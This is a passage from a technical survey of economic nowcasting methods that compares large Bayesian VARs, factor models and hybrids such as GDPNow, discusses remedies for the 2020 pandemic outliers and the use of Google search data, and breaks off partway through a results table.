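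The comparison has other limits. The New York Fed had not published past probability distributions, so Cimadomo and colleagues could compare log scores only among their own models. The Staff Nowcast also used a different and larger set of series, so the test compares two complete systems rather than shrinkage and factors on the same data. The bank only began publishing its nowcasts in April 2016, so those for most of the period must be reconstructions too. The Staff Nowcast was not a weak benchmark, though, since Domenico Giannone helped to develop both systems.

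### The same data for every method

In *Point and Density Forecasts for the Euro Area Using Bayesian VARs*, Berg and Henzel (2014) applied every large method to the same 22 quarterly euro-area series. They forecast GDP growth and consumer price inflation for 1991–2011, making 84 forecasts at each horizon, and always estimated the models on 15 years of data.

Besides a large BVAR, they tested factor-augmented BVARs, which combine growth and inflation with one or three principal components and shrink the coefficients. They also averaged 20 small models, each with growth, inflation and one other series. The table gives root mean squared errors (RMSE), in percentage points of quarterly growth, and average log scores:

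| Method | Growth, 1 quarter: RMSE | Log score | Growth, 4 quarters: RMSE | Log score | Inflation, 1 quarter: RMSE | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past average | 0.62 | −1.96 | 0.63 | −2.32 | 0.39 | −1.87 |
| Variable's own past | 0.56 | −1.61 | 0.64 | −1.98 | 0.27 | −1.80 |
| Average of 20 small models | 0.57 | −1.58 | 0.74 | −1.99 | 0.26 | −1.69 |
| BVAR with one factor | 0.50 | −1.55 | 0.69 | −2.02 | 0.25 | −1.59 |
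| BVAR with three factors | 0.48 | −1.53 | 0.65 | −2.06 | 0.26 | −1.53 |
| Large BVAR | 0.45 | −1.67 | 0.63 | −2.34 | 0.26 | −1.68 |

The large BVAR has the best central forecast of growth one quarter ahead, with a squared error 12% below that of the three-factor version, but its log score is worse than that of a model that uses only growth's own past. Koop found the same contrast between central forecasts and log scores with 168 variables, and here it appears with 22. The large BVAR's log scores got worse when it used all 44 available series. But when Berg and Henzel estimated on all earlier data instead of the latest 15 years, one version of the large BVAR had the best log score for inflation at both horizons. Short samples therefore account for at least part of the poor log scores.

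Most of the differences for growth are not statistically significant. A year ahead, no model beat the past average on squared error, so the 22 series contained little usable information about growth that far out.

Pirschel and Wolters (2015), in *Forecasting with Large Datasets*, ran a similar test at the Kiel Institute with 123 quarterly German series. They forecast 11 variables, including growth, inflation, wages and interest rates, for late 1994 to 2013. To combine the results, they divided each variable's squared errors by its variance and added them up. These are the totals relative to those of autoregressions:

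| Quarters ahead | Large BVAR | Factor-augmented BVAR | Regression on factors | Dynamic factor model | Average of 122 small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.09 |

One quarter ahead, the large BVAR and the factor methods perform similarly. At longer horizons, the two Bayesian models, which use shrinkage, are clearly better. Pirschel and Wolters conclude that shrinkage is essential at these horizons, but the methods also differ in how they produce forecasts. The Bayesian models forecast one quarter at a time, with each forecast fed into the next, while the other methods in the table use a separate regression for each horizon. Some of the gap at eight quarters may come from this difference.

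For GDP growth alone, the gains were modest. The large BVAR's relative squared error was 0.88 one quarter ahead and 1.00 a year ahead. Before 2008, a regression on one series, the ifo survey of about 7,000 German firms, forecast one quarter ahead as well as the large BVAR with 123 series (0.84 against 0.86).

### Professional forecasters and panel regressions

A central bank may care more about whether a BVAR forecasts better than economists do than about whether it beats a factor model. *Forecasting Economic Activity with Mixed Frequency Bayesian VARs* (Brave, Butters and Justiniano, 2016) compares a 37-variable BVAR with the Blue Chip survey, which averages business economists' forecasts every month. The comparison uses real-time data for 2004 to early 2016 and covers 138 monthly sets of forecasts.

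The table shows how much smaller the BVAR's root mean squared error was than the survey's, in percent. The columns are named for the months in which economists forecast second-quarter growth, and the other quarters follow the same pattern:

| Quarters ahead | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 11 | −16 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | −4 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 9 |

The BVAR was better than the professional forecasters three and four quarters ahead, but clearly worse at estimating a quarter that had just ended, when professionals can draw on many details that the model lacks. The comparison slightly favours the BVAR, because the survey takes place in the first two business days of the month, while the model used data up to about the middle of the month. But two more weeks of data should matter little for growth a year away, and the results were similar against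 the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose timing is closer to the model's.

Brave and colleagues also repeated the exercise with smaller models. The 37-variable model's nowcast errors were 25% smaller than those of a seven-variable version but only 6% smaller than those of a 23-variable one, so most of the benefit again came from the first twenty or so variables. The 37-variable model's errors were also about 20% smaller than those of Schorfheide and Song's 11-variable model, with the largest gains during the 2007–2009 recession and the slow recovery.

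These results provide little direct evidence about factor models. Brave and colleagues cite earlier work in which the Blue Chip survey beat factor models one and two quarters ahead, so a BVAR that roughly matches the survey at those horizons is at least a strong competitor. *Looking down the road with ALEX* (Brave, Butters and Fogarty, 2020) later introduced a larger Chicago Fed model, a mixed-frequency BVAR with 107 indicators.

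A BVAR did less well in *Nowcasting and aggregation* (Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues, 2025), which nowcasts euro-area GDP by nowcasting GDP in 19 member countries and adding up the results. The paper's panel MIDAS regressions use the same coefficients on the indicators for every country. This gives up to 19 times as many observations per coefficient, but it introduces bias if the countries respond differently. A version of the lasso selects among 64 economic series and a set of newspaper indicators.

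The next table gives root mean squared errors relative to a MIDAS regression on euro-area totals. The columns show nowcasts made two months before the end of the quarter, one month before, and at the end:

| Method | 2016–2022: 2 months | 1 month | End | 2016–2019: 2 months | 1 month | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-frequency BVAR | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| Panel regression | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1.64 | 1.88 | 2.17 |
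| Separate regression per country | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Combination of MIDAS nowcasts | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The combination beats the BVAR in the same five of the six columns with or without the newspaper data. The panel regression alone was far worse than the BVAR before the pandemic.

This is weak evidence against large BVARs, because the BVAR had only seven variables. The combination also had some benefit of hindsight, since Babii and colleagues chose its three components partly by looking at where each type of model had performed best, though they report similar results with other choices.

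### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Economy | Test period | Data | Variables in main BVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cimadomo and colleagues | US | 2005–2018 | real-time | 18 |
| Brave and colleagues | US | 2004–2016 | real-time | 37 |
| Berg and Henzel | euro area | 1991–2011 | revised | 22 |
| Pirschel and Wolters | Germany | 1994–2013 | revised | 123 |
| Babii and colleagues | euro area | 2016–2022 | real-time | 7 |

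The two studies with revised data also used complete quarters for every series, so they tested only forecasting. A method's ability to handle the ragged edge could not affect the results.

The panel regression's results show that the choice of test period can reverse a ranking. The 16 quarters before the pandemic account for less than 0.2% of the total squared error in the euro-area benchmark's end-of-quarter nowcasts for 2016–2022, so an average over the whole period almost entirely measures performance in the pandemic. In Germany, ending the test in 2007 lowers the large BVAR's relative error for growth a year ahead from 1.00 to 0.87.

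Forecast accuracy depends on the target variable because some series are inherently harder to predict. German GDP growth has no significant correlation with its own past, while US growth is correlated with its last two values. In the Kiel study, the factor-augmented BVAR reduced the squared error one quarter ahead by 44% for wages but only 14% for GDP growth. A paper that reports only GDP will make large models look less useful than one that reports a dozen variables.

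As in the earlier US tests, the size of the apparent gain depends on the benchmark. For growth one quarter ahead, the squared error of Berg and Henzel's large BVAR is 0.53 times that of a forecast based on the past average, and 0.65 times that of a forecast based on growth's own past values.

Tuning may be the most important difference, and Pirschel and Wolters measured its effect. They normally chose the number of lags and factors with statistical criteria, and the BVAR's tightness by matching in-sample fit. They then tested how well each model would have forecast if a forecaster had known the best settings for each year in advance. The dynamic factor model's total squared error one quarter ahead fell from 7.01 to 2.53, well below the large BVAR's, which fell only from 6.74 to 5.15.

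Part of that gain is luck. Pirschel and Wolters tried 160 versions of the factor model (10 choices for the number of factors, four for the number of factor lags and four for the number of ordinary lags), but only 40 versions of the large BVAR. The best of 160 will look better in any given year than the best of 40, even if all the versions are equally good on average.

A forecaster also cannot identify those settings in time to use them. When Pirschel and Wolters chose settings by their accuracy over the previous four quarters, the factor model's error rose to 9.91. The same rule raised the large BVAR's error for forecasts eight quarters ahead from 12.6 to 33.3. Four quarters are far too few to show whether a setting's accuracy is due to chance.

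The studies disagree about how much the BVAR's prior matters. Berg and Henzel found no general benefit from choosing the tightness by marginal likelihood. Brave and colleagues found that setting the prior this way reduced nowcast errors by roughly 20% compared with standard values. About half of that reduction came from also estimating the scale of each variable's errors. Brave and colleagues used a larger, mixed-frequency model in levels, so the standard values may have suited it less well.

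### Averaging

If no method is reliably best, a forecaster can average several. For two unbiased forecasts with typical errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a correlation of ρ between the errors, the simple average has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}$$

If both typical errors are 2.0 points, the average has a typical error of 1.6 when ρ is 0.3 and 1.95 when ρ is 0.9. A BVAR and a factor model that use similar data produce very similar nowcasts, so averaging them should help only a little. Averaging either one with a survey or a model that has different inputs is better.

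Giving the better forecast more weight reduces the average's error only slightly. If the typical errors are 2.0 and 2.2 and their correlation ρ is 0.8, the best weights are 73% and 27%, which reduce the average's error from 1.99 with equal weights to 1.97. If a short sample leads the forecaster to reverse the weights, the error rises to 2.06.

Berg and Henzel's results roughly agree with this. Weights chosen from past performance left their inflation errors unchanged and slightly raised the error for growth a year ahead, from 0.74 to 0.75. They conclude that optimising the weights does not help, although it reduced the error for growth one quarter ahead from 0.57 to 0.52.

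The choice of forecasts to average matters more. In both the euro-area and the German study, averages of many tiny models had larger errors for growth one quarter ahead than a large BVAR, because each tiny model ignored nearly all the data. Averaging different settings of one good model worked better. In the Kiel study, this reduced the large BVAR's total error one quarter ahead from 6.56 to 6.18 and avoided the risk of picking one bad setting, but it did not help four or eight quarters ahead.

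### GDPNow and other hybrids

Another option is the factor-augmented BVAR, which combines the methods in one model. It had the lowest combined error at every horizon in the German study and some of the best log scores in the euro-area one. Pirschel and Wolters also tried it without the prior, but it forecast so poorly that they left out the results. Koop's factor models without a prior also forecast poorly in short samples.

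The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow is a different kind of hybrid. According to FRED's *Table Data* page for the series, it combines a factor model and Bayesian VARs with *bridge equations*. These are regressions that link parts of GDP to the monthly data behind them. For example, a bridge equation can predict investment in buildings from monthly construction spending. GDPNow forecasts 13 components of GDP and adds them up with the BEA's weighting method. The Atlanta Fed makes no subjective adjustments to the result.

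This structure makes changes in the nowcast easy to trace. On 6 March 2026, GDPNow's estimate of first-quarter growth fell to 2.1%, from 3.0% four days earlier. The update, quoted by investingLive (2026), put consumption growth at 1.8% instead of 2.8% and private investment growth at 6.8% instead of 7.9%. Consumption is about 70% of GDP and private investment about 18%, so the two changes together account for

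$$0.70 \times (-1.0) + 0.18 \times (-1.1) \approx -0.9$$

percentage points, which is the whole revision. A standard dynamic factor model gives no such breakdown by component of GDP.

By 9 April the estimate was down to 1.3%. The first official figure, about three weeks later, was 2.0%.

GDPNow did worse in the previous quarter. Its last estimate of GDP growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 3.0%, and the prediction market Kalshi stood at 2.8%, according to *GDP Forecasts for 2025Q4* (2026) on the economics blog Economist Writing Every Day. The first official figure was 1.4%. In April 2025, the blog had found that a simple average of GDPNow and Kalshi was the best predictor of the first official figure. This time the average, 2.9%, didn't help because both estimates were too high by similar amounts.

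The blog's follow-up, *GDP Forecasts for the First Quarter of 2026* (2026), traces most of the forecast error to cuts in government spending. That autumn's government shutdown fell in the same quarter. An economist could have lowered the government component by hand, but GDPNow's rules do not allow such adjustments.

GDPNow's miss of 1.6 points for late 2025 was about as large as the typical errors in the 2005–2018 contest. The New York Fed's factor model missed by 2.9 points in early 2025, well above those errors. The two misses come from different quarters, so they don't show which bank's model is more accurate.

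## Forecast uncertainty and the pandemic observations

A *density forecast* assigns a probability to every range of outcomes. Large BVARs produce them easily, but most of the versions described so far assume that the typical size of shocks stays constant. That assumption was already inaccurate before 2020, and in April 2020 it made some forecasts useless.

### Where the spread comes from

To simulate one possible future, the computer draws a tightness λ and a set of coefficients, then adds a random shock for each coming month. Each simulated month feeds into the next, and thousands of these simulations make up the density forecast. Its spread therefore reflects uncertainty about the tightness, the coefficients and future shocks.

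With one variable, measured from its mean, and one lag, the variance of the forecast for next month is

$$\text{Var}(y_{T+1}) = \sigma^2 + y_T^2\,\Big(E\big[\text{Var}(\beta\mid\lambda)\big] + \text{Var}\big(E[\beta\mid\lambda]\big)\Big)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the shock and β is the coefficient on the latest value, $y_T$. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for the shock and 0.10 for β at any given tightness λ, and that different plausible values of λ move the mean of β by 0.05 either way. If the variable is 2 points above its mean, the variance is 0.25 + 4 × (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.30, and future shocks account for 83% of it. If the variable is 30 points below its mean, the variance is 11.5, and nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about β and λ. A model with a fixed λ omits the last term, but the omission matters little in normal times.

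### Shocks that change size

Chan (2023) recounts in *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* that US macroeconomic shocks were large in the 1970s, became much smaller in the early 1980s and grew again in the 2007–2009 recession. A model with constant variance averages over these periods. If shocks have a standard deviation of 1 in half the months and 2 in the other half, the model estimates a standard deviation of about 1.58 throughout. A band meant to contain 68% of outcomes then contains 89% in calm months and only 57% in turbulent ones. The log predictive score is on average 0.11 points lower per forecast than it would be with the right standard deviation each month.

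*Stochastic volatility* lets the variance of each shock change gradually:

$$h_{i,t} = \mu_i + \phi_i\,(h_{i,t-1} - \mu_i) + \eta_{i,t}$$

The variable $h_{i,t}$ is the logarithm of the variance of shock *i* in month *t*, $\mu_i$ is its long-run average, and $\eta_{i,t}$ is a random change. The closer $\phi_i$ is to 1, the longer a rise in volatility lasts. Many models set $\phi_i$ to 1, which makes $h_{i,t}$ a random walk.

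The gains from stochastic volatility are substantial. In *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) compared BVARs of 16 monthly US series with and without stochastic volatility. Including it raised the joint log score of one-month-ahead forecasts by an average of 2.1 points a month in 1975–1984, 1.4 in 1985–2007 and 2.8 in 2008–2014. That is roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points per variable, similar to the gain in the made-up example.

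### Making it work in large systems

The fast formulas for conjugate priors work only if every equation gives a particular month the same relative weight. They therefore cannot be used if the employment shock becomes more volatile in some month and the interest-rate shock does not, because only the employment equation should give that month less weight.

One solution is to let a single factor scale all the variances and covariances together. This keeps the shortcut, and the computing time grows only with the cube of the number of variables *n*. The approximation is reasonable, since one common component explained about 66% of the movement in the volatilities of 14 US series in earlier work that Chan cites. But it cannot represent a month in which only some shocks are large.

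The more flexible approach orders the variables and models each one's forecast error as a combination of the errors of the variables before it, plus a shock with its own volatility. With $n$ variables, drawing all the coefficients at once takes time proportional to $n^6$. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2019), in *Large Bayesian vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility and non-conjugate priors*, proposed drawing them one equation at a time, which reduces this to $n^4$, by a factor of about 400 for 20 variables and 17,000 for 131. Their method also permits tighter shrinkage on the lags of other variables than on a variable's own lags, which the conjugate prior rules out.

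The 2019 algorithm contained a mistake, which the three economists corrected with Joshua Chan in 2022. Suppose employment comes first in the order and output second, and output's error is half of employment's error plus a shock of its own. Changing the employment coefficients changes the employment error, and therefore the part of output's error attributed to its own shock. The output data therefore contain information about the employment coefficients, but the original algorithm ignored it when drawing them. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022) describes the corrected step, which sets one equation's coefficients to zero, computes the residuals of the whole system, and uses all of them to draw those coefficients.

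The correction need not make the method much slower. According to *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026), the released code does extra computation in proportion to the number of variables, but only because of how it arranges the data.

Another weakness is that the order of the variables can affect the results. *Large Order-Invariant Bayesian VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (2021) shows that, under the usual kind of prior, the expected variance of a variable's forecast error doubles with each place in the order. The sixteenth variable would start with 32,768 times the variance of the first, for no economic reason. Chan cites a test with four variables in which the order hardly affected central forecasts but could change the density forecasts substantially. In the 16-variable model, however, Carriero and colleagues tried 640 random orders at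 each of four dates around the pandemic and found mostly small differences. Sixty years of monthly data probably outweigh this feature of the prior.

### One month in a sum of squares

If errors are measured in standard deviations, a hundred normal months add about 100 to the sum of squared errors, while one error of 30 standard deviations adds 900. That one error raises the estimated standard deviation from 1 to 3.1, which makes the forecast bands for every future month about three times as wide.

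The coefficients suffer too. Suppose that in those hundred months the squared values of a variable sum to 100 and the products of each value with the next sum to 30, so the least-squares coefficient on its first lag is 0.30. Then the variable is −3 in March and −30 in April. With this one extra pair, the coefficient becomes

$$\frac{30 + (-3)(-30)}{100 + (-3)^2} = \frac{120}{109} = 1.10$$

A coefficient above one means that the forecast falls further every month, to −33 in May and −36 in June.

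The pandemic observations also distorted forecasts from the 16-variable BVAR with constant variance. US payroll employment fell by about 15% in April 2020, nearly 16 times the largest previous monthly fall. Payrolls rose in May, but using data through April, the model's median forecast for May growth was −136% at an annual rate, measured in logarithms, which means another fall of about 11% in a single month. The version with stochastic volatility forecast −17.8%, or a fall of about 1.5% in the month, because it assigned April a very high variance and hence little weight.

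Choosing the tightness of the shrinkage from the data let the pandemic observations distort the estimates more. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) used a smaller monthly VAR and found that including March to May 2020 as ordinary observations sharply increased the estimate of λ, which loosened the shrinkage. The coefficients could then change enough to fit three extraordinary months, and the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment became explosive.

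### Leave the months out

The simplest remedy is to estimate the coefficients without the extreme months. In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) did this with their existing 11-variable model. They ended the estimation sample in January 2020 but started each forecast from the newest data. They published the forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021.

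The first results were poor. At the end of April, the median forecast for second-quarter GDP was a 2.8% fall within the quarter, but GDP fell 9.4%. The forecast for unemployment was 5.2%, but it averaged 13.1%. Apart from financial data, the model's latest figures were for March, when lockdowns had only just begun. Professional forecasters, who had a week or two longer and could use their own judgement, came much closer.

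A month later the forecasts were too pessimistic. They put GDP 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, but actual GDP returned to its pre-pandemic level during the forecast period. Even when April is left out of the estimation, the forecasts still start from the April data. If a variable keeps 90% of its deviation each month, a fall of 30 standard deviations still leaves it 16 below normal after six months. Estimating on all the data gave even worse forecasts, with the median more than 40% below the December 2019 level by the end of 2020.

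From July 2020, the model's forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters, and often more accurate. Schorfheide and Song therefore recommend dropping the data from March to June 2020 and using the data after that. Their published version (2024) still presents this method as a promising alternative to elaborate models of outliers.

Estimating a model only on normal months can make its forecast bands too narrow, because the model then treats the next month's shocks as normal in size. In July 2020, unemployment fell faster than the model's 90% band allowed, and in December the band for consumption two quarters ahead was also too narrow.

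### Scale the variance

Lenza and Primiceri keep the extreme months but multiply the usual shocks by a factor $s_t$:

$$Y_t = c + A_1Y_{t-1} + \dots + A_pY_{t-p} + s_t\,u_t$$

The factor equals 1 until February 2020. It takes separate values for March, April and May, and then fades:

$$s_{May+j} = 1 + (s_{May} - 1)\,\rho^{\,j}$$

where *j* is the number of months after May. Dividing the whole equation for each month by $s_t$ turns the model back into an ordinary BVAR on rescaled data. The fast conjugate formulas therefore still work, and the computer can estimate the factors together with the tightness.

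The estimates were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. April 2020 therefore had about 1/4,900 of the weight of a normal month. With these weights, the coefficients were very similar to those from a sample ending in February 2020, and λ hardly changed.

Lenza and Primiceri's approach differs from dropping the pandemic data in its forecasts. If ρ is 0.8, the most likely value under their prior, shocks are still 16 times their normal size in June 2020, five times in December and 2.3 times the following May. They forecast employment, consumption and prices given the path of unemployment that business economists expected, and got much wider bands than a model estimated without the pandemic data. They concluded that ignoring the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty".

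That argument rested on plausibility, since nobody could test it in mid-2020. With data only through May, the prior alone determined how quickly the shocks were assumed to fade. When Schorfheide and Song later applied the method to their own model, the central forecasts were similar to their original ones, but the shocks faded so slowly that the forecast bands looked unreasonably wide in hindsight. The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), says only that dropping the data "may" underestimate uncertainty. Since Schorfheide and Song's own bands were sometimes too narrow, the right width for 2020 was probably in between.

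The method also requires the forecaster to know when the unusual period began, and it scales the shocks to every variable by the same factor. Using a common factor was easy to justify in April 2020, but it would be a poor fit for a strike or a one-off tax rebate.

### Allow for outliers

Carriero and colleagues let the model estimate which observations are extreme. Ordinary stochastic volatility handled the central forecasts of 2020 fairly well, but it treats every rise in volatility as lasting. Its estimate of the typical size of payroll shocks rose from below 10 annualised percentage points before the pandemic to nearly 60 in April, and the density forecasts carried that level forward.

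The remedy is to multiply each shock by a further factor that lasts only one month:

$$o_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } 1 - p_i \\ \text{between 2 and 20} & \text{with probability } p_i \end{cases}$$

The model estimates the probability $p_i$ separately for each variable. Carriero and colleagues prefer a version that also gives the shocks a Student-*t* distribution, which allows frequent small outliers as well as rare large ones. In that version, total payroll volatility jumped to about 90 in April 2020, but the lasting part peaked at only about 12. The forecast bands for later months were therefore much narrower than with ordinary stochastic volatility.

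They compared several models by their total log scores one month ahead. The table shows the difference from ordinary stochastic volatility:

| Period | Outliers | Outliers and Student-*t* shocks | Extreme values treated as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1984 | 33.2 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| 1985–2007 | −9.7 | −41.9 | −6.6 |
| 2008–2014 | 29.5 | 21.5 | −56.3 |
| March 2020–February 2021 | 232.6 | 225.3 | −739.5 |
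| July 2020–February 2021 only | −1.4 | 3.2 | −66.2 |

Almost all the gain from allowing for outliers during the pandemic came from March to June 2020. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007, allowing for them slightly reduced the score. During the pandemic year, the constant-variance model scored 8,167 points lower than the model with ordinary stochastic volatility.

The last column shows the risk of dropping data. That model discards extreme values both in estimation and as starting points for forecasts, which goes further than Schorfheide and Song did. Its forecast bands are too narrow to allow for another extreme month, so its log score worsens sharply when one occurs.

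Carriero and colleagues prefer the version with Student-*t* shocks because of its long-range forecasts, even though it had lower scores in most periods. Over 1975–2017, its central forecasts were about as accurate as those from ordinary stochastic volatility. Its density forecasts two years ahead were up to 15% better on a measure that is less sensitive to extreme outcomes than the log score. The largest gain was for personal income, which often jumps when the government changes taxes or transfers.

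The model assumes that outliers occur independently across variables and months, which fits 2020 poorly because nearly everything collapsed together that spring. Still, a version with a single outlier factor shared by all variables did no better. It detected almost no outliers before the pandemic, so it missed those that affect only one series.

### Drop linearity

Huber, Koop and colleagues (2020) replaced the linear equations with regression trees in *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs*. A tree sorts months by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether industrial production fell last month, and predicts one value for each group. When they fitted a single tree to German data, adding the first half of 2020 created a new branch for months after a collapse in industrial production and left the rest of the tree unchanged. In a linear model, by contrast, an extreme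 month changes the coefficients that apply to every other month.

Their full model adds up 250 small trees for each variable. They used it to nowcast GDP growth in four countries from 2011 to mid-2020, with six variables and the data available at the time. The table compares it with a linear mixed-frequency VAR for nowcasts made after the third month of each quarter. The last two columns show how much each model's total log score fell in the first two quarters of 2020:

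| Country | Root mean squared error to 2019: linear | Trees | To mid-2020: linear | Trees | Log score lost in 2020: linear | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 78 | 40 |
| Spain | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2.96 | 2.81 | 593 | 341 |
| France | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.50 | 2.06 | 1,093 | 720 |
| Italy | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.56 | 1.76 | 566 | 307 |

Huber and colleagues emphasise the large improvement in the log score. But even in Germany, the best case, the score fell by 40 points in two quarters, which means that the density forecasts gave the outcomes almost no probability. Once 2020 is included, the trees' central nowcasts were less accurate than the linear ones in three of the four countries. This is unsurprising, because a tree predicts averages of past outcomes, and before the spring of 2020 those included no group of months in which GDP fell by a tenth.

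The comparison also cannot show that nonlinearity caused the gain. The linear model had constant variance, and Huber and colleagues attribute most of the gain to wider bands during the pandemic. They did not test a linear model with stochastic volatility and outliers, which might have done as well.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice among the linear remedies matters little for estimating coefficients today, because all of them give the spring of 2020 almost no weight. Dropping four months is the easiest remedy. For density forecasts, outlier-augmented volatility has the best evidence, and it can adjust to the next extreme month without anyone having to treat that month as special.

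None of the linear remedies helps if the relationships between variables change. In *Tracking the economy at high frequency*, Bajaña-Villagómez, García-Albán and colleagues (2025) report that sales in Ecuador fell by nearly 40% at the height of the lockdown while private credit kept growing. They attribute this partly to banks letting customers postpone payments. In the 2015–2016 recession, credit and sales had fallen together. A larger variance makes such a combination less surprising but does not help predict it.

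### What factor models did

Long before the pandemic, users of factor models removed extreme values by comparing each value's distance from the series' median with the series' *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of the data. If the middle half of monthly payroll growth rates lies between 0.1% and 0.3%, the range is 0.2 percentage points. With a median of 0.2% and a threshold of five times the range, the rule removes anything below −0.8% or above 1.2%. This keeps extreme values from distorting the estimated loadings, but in April 2020 it would also have removed the data showing that the economy had collapsed.

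Later factor models adopted remedies similar to those used in BVARs. Antolín-Díaz, Drechsel and Petrella give the noise in each series a Student-*t* distribution, so that an extreme value in one series has little effect on the common factor. The model for Ecuador, which combines 17 weekly, monthly and quarterly series, has stochastic volatility, and its designers cite the pandemic as a reason. The New York Fed made similar changes when it rebuilt its model in 2023. The problem therefore affected both kinds of model, and neither has an obvious advantage in handling it.

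### The live nowcasts of early 2020

Cimadomo and colleagues also ran their mixed-frequency BVARs as the pandemic unfolded. Their nowcasts of first-quarter GDP growth fell sharply in early April, when the first data for March arrived, and continued to fall as more came in. The New York Fed's factor model showed the same pattern. The official estimate of 29 April was still lower than the median nowcast, though within the blocked BVAR's range of plausible outcomes.

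On 22 May, the blocked model's median forecast was that GDP would fall by about 5.3% in 2020 as a whole. Its density forecast was much wider than in January or early April. The model had constant variance, so some of this widening probably came from uncertain coefficients applied to an extreme starting point, as in the one-variable example.

This forecast was far more sensible than those of the constant-variance model that predicted another collapse in payrolls. Blocking may have helped, because it normally uses only complete quarters for estimation, and on 22 May the last complete quarter had ended in March. The April figures could then affect the forecast's starting point without distorting the coefficients.

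The forecast was nevertheless too pessimistic. The first official estimate put the fall in GDP for 2020 at 3.5%, and later revisions reduced it to a little over 2%. The model also assigned most of the probability to a fall in consumer prices, but they rose by about 1%. Schorfheide and Song's forecasts from the same month were also too pessimistic about GDP. Both models were estimated on data that included earlier recessions, in which output recovered slowly, whereas in 2020 much of the lost output returned within months as businesses reopened.

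## Search, text and payment data as predictors

In nowcasting, "big data" has so far mostly meant large collections of official statistics and surveys designed to measure the economy, such as FRED-MD. It can also mean by-products of digital activity, such as web searches, news articles and card payments. These are available within days, but they were not created to measure GDP, so researchers first have to turn them into usable series. The 18-variable BVAR of Cimadomo and colleagues already includes one such series, an index of policy uncertainty based largely on counts of newspaper articles.

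### Web searches

Google Trends publishes search volumes as an index, not as counts. It divides the searches for a term in a region by all searches there, then scales these shares so that the highest in the chosen period equals 100. The index can therefore fall while the number of searches for the term rises. If 50 of 10,000 searches concern unemployment benefits in the peak year, and 60 of 20,000 do five years later, the index falls from 100 to 60.

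Google calculates the index from a sample of searches, so the figures for a given past week vary by a few percent depending on the day they are downloaded. Forecasters can reduce this noise by averaging several downloads. They also have to choose which search terms to use. Single words can be ambiguous ("apple" may be a fruit or a computer), so Google sorts searches into about 30 broad categories and 250 narrower ones.

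Choi and Varian (2012), in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, ran some of the best-known early tests while working at Google. Their basic model predicted US car sales from sales one month and twelve months earlier. They added searches in two categories, "Trucks & SUVs" and "Automotive Insurance", and made forecasts from June 2005 to mid-2011. A second model predicted weekly claims for unemployment benefits from the previous week's claims, with and without searches about jobs and welfare. The table gives mean absolute errors in percent:

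| Series and period | Without searches | With searches |
|---|---|---|
| Car sales, whole test | 6.34 | 5.66 |
| Car sales, recession of 2007–2009 | 8.86 | 6.96 |
| Benefit claims, whole test | 3.37 | 3.68 |
| Benefit claims, recession of 2007–2009 | 3.98 | 3.44 |

Searches helped most in the recession. For benefit claims, they raised the error by 9% over the whole test, so they must have made the forecasts clearly worse outside the recession. The car result also somewhat overstates how much searches help. After some experimentation, Choi and Varian picked the two search categories because these improved the fit over the whole sample, which included the months they then forecast.

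The car result has not held up well in other countries. *Nowcasting unemployment rate and new car sales in south-western Europe* reports little evidence that search data improve predictions of car sales. They did improve unemployment nowcasts in three of the four countries it covers (Portugal, France and Italy), but the gains sometimes differed considerably between test periods. *Now- and Backcasting Initial Claims with High-Dimensional Daily Internet Search-Volume Data* uses more detailed search data to predict US unemployment benefit claims, and its models with many daily search terms substantially outperformed those without them.

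### Searches and GDP

GDP is harder to predict because no single search category corresponds to it. Ferrara and Simoni (2020), in *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, used 296 categories for each of six euro-area countries, or 1,776 weekly series. To remove seasonal patterns, they calculated each series' growth over 52 weeks, and then the change in that growth over 13 weeks.

They first regress GDP growth on a survey, industrial production and one search category at a time, and keep the category if its *t*-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) exceeds a threshold. They then put the official data and the remaining categories into a ridge regression. They recommend strict thresholds of about 2.3 or 2.6. Even at 2.3, about 2% of useless categories pass by chance, or 36 out of 1,776, so the ridge regression still has to suppress some noise.

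They use a separate regression for each of the 13 weeks of the quarter. The table gives root mean squared errors for euro-area growth, in percentage points. For 2008–2009 it shows searches alone, without the first step, because that version did best in most weeks:

| Week | Newest official data | Searches and official data, 2014–2016 | Official data only, 2014–2016 | Searches and official data, 2017–2018 | Official data only, 2017–2018 | Searches only, 2008–2009 | Official data only, 2008–2009 |
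|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.29 | – | 0.35 | – | 1.46 | – |
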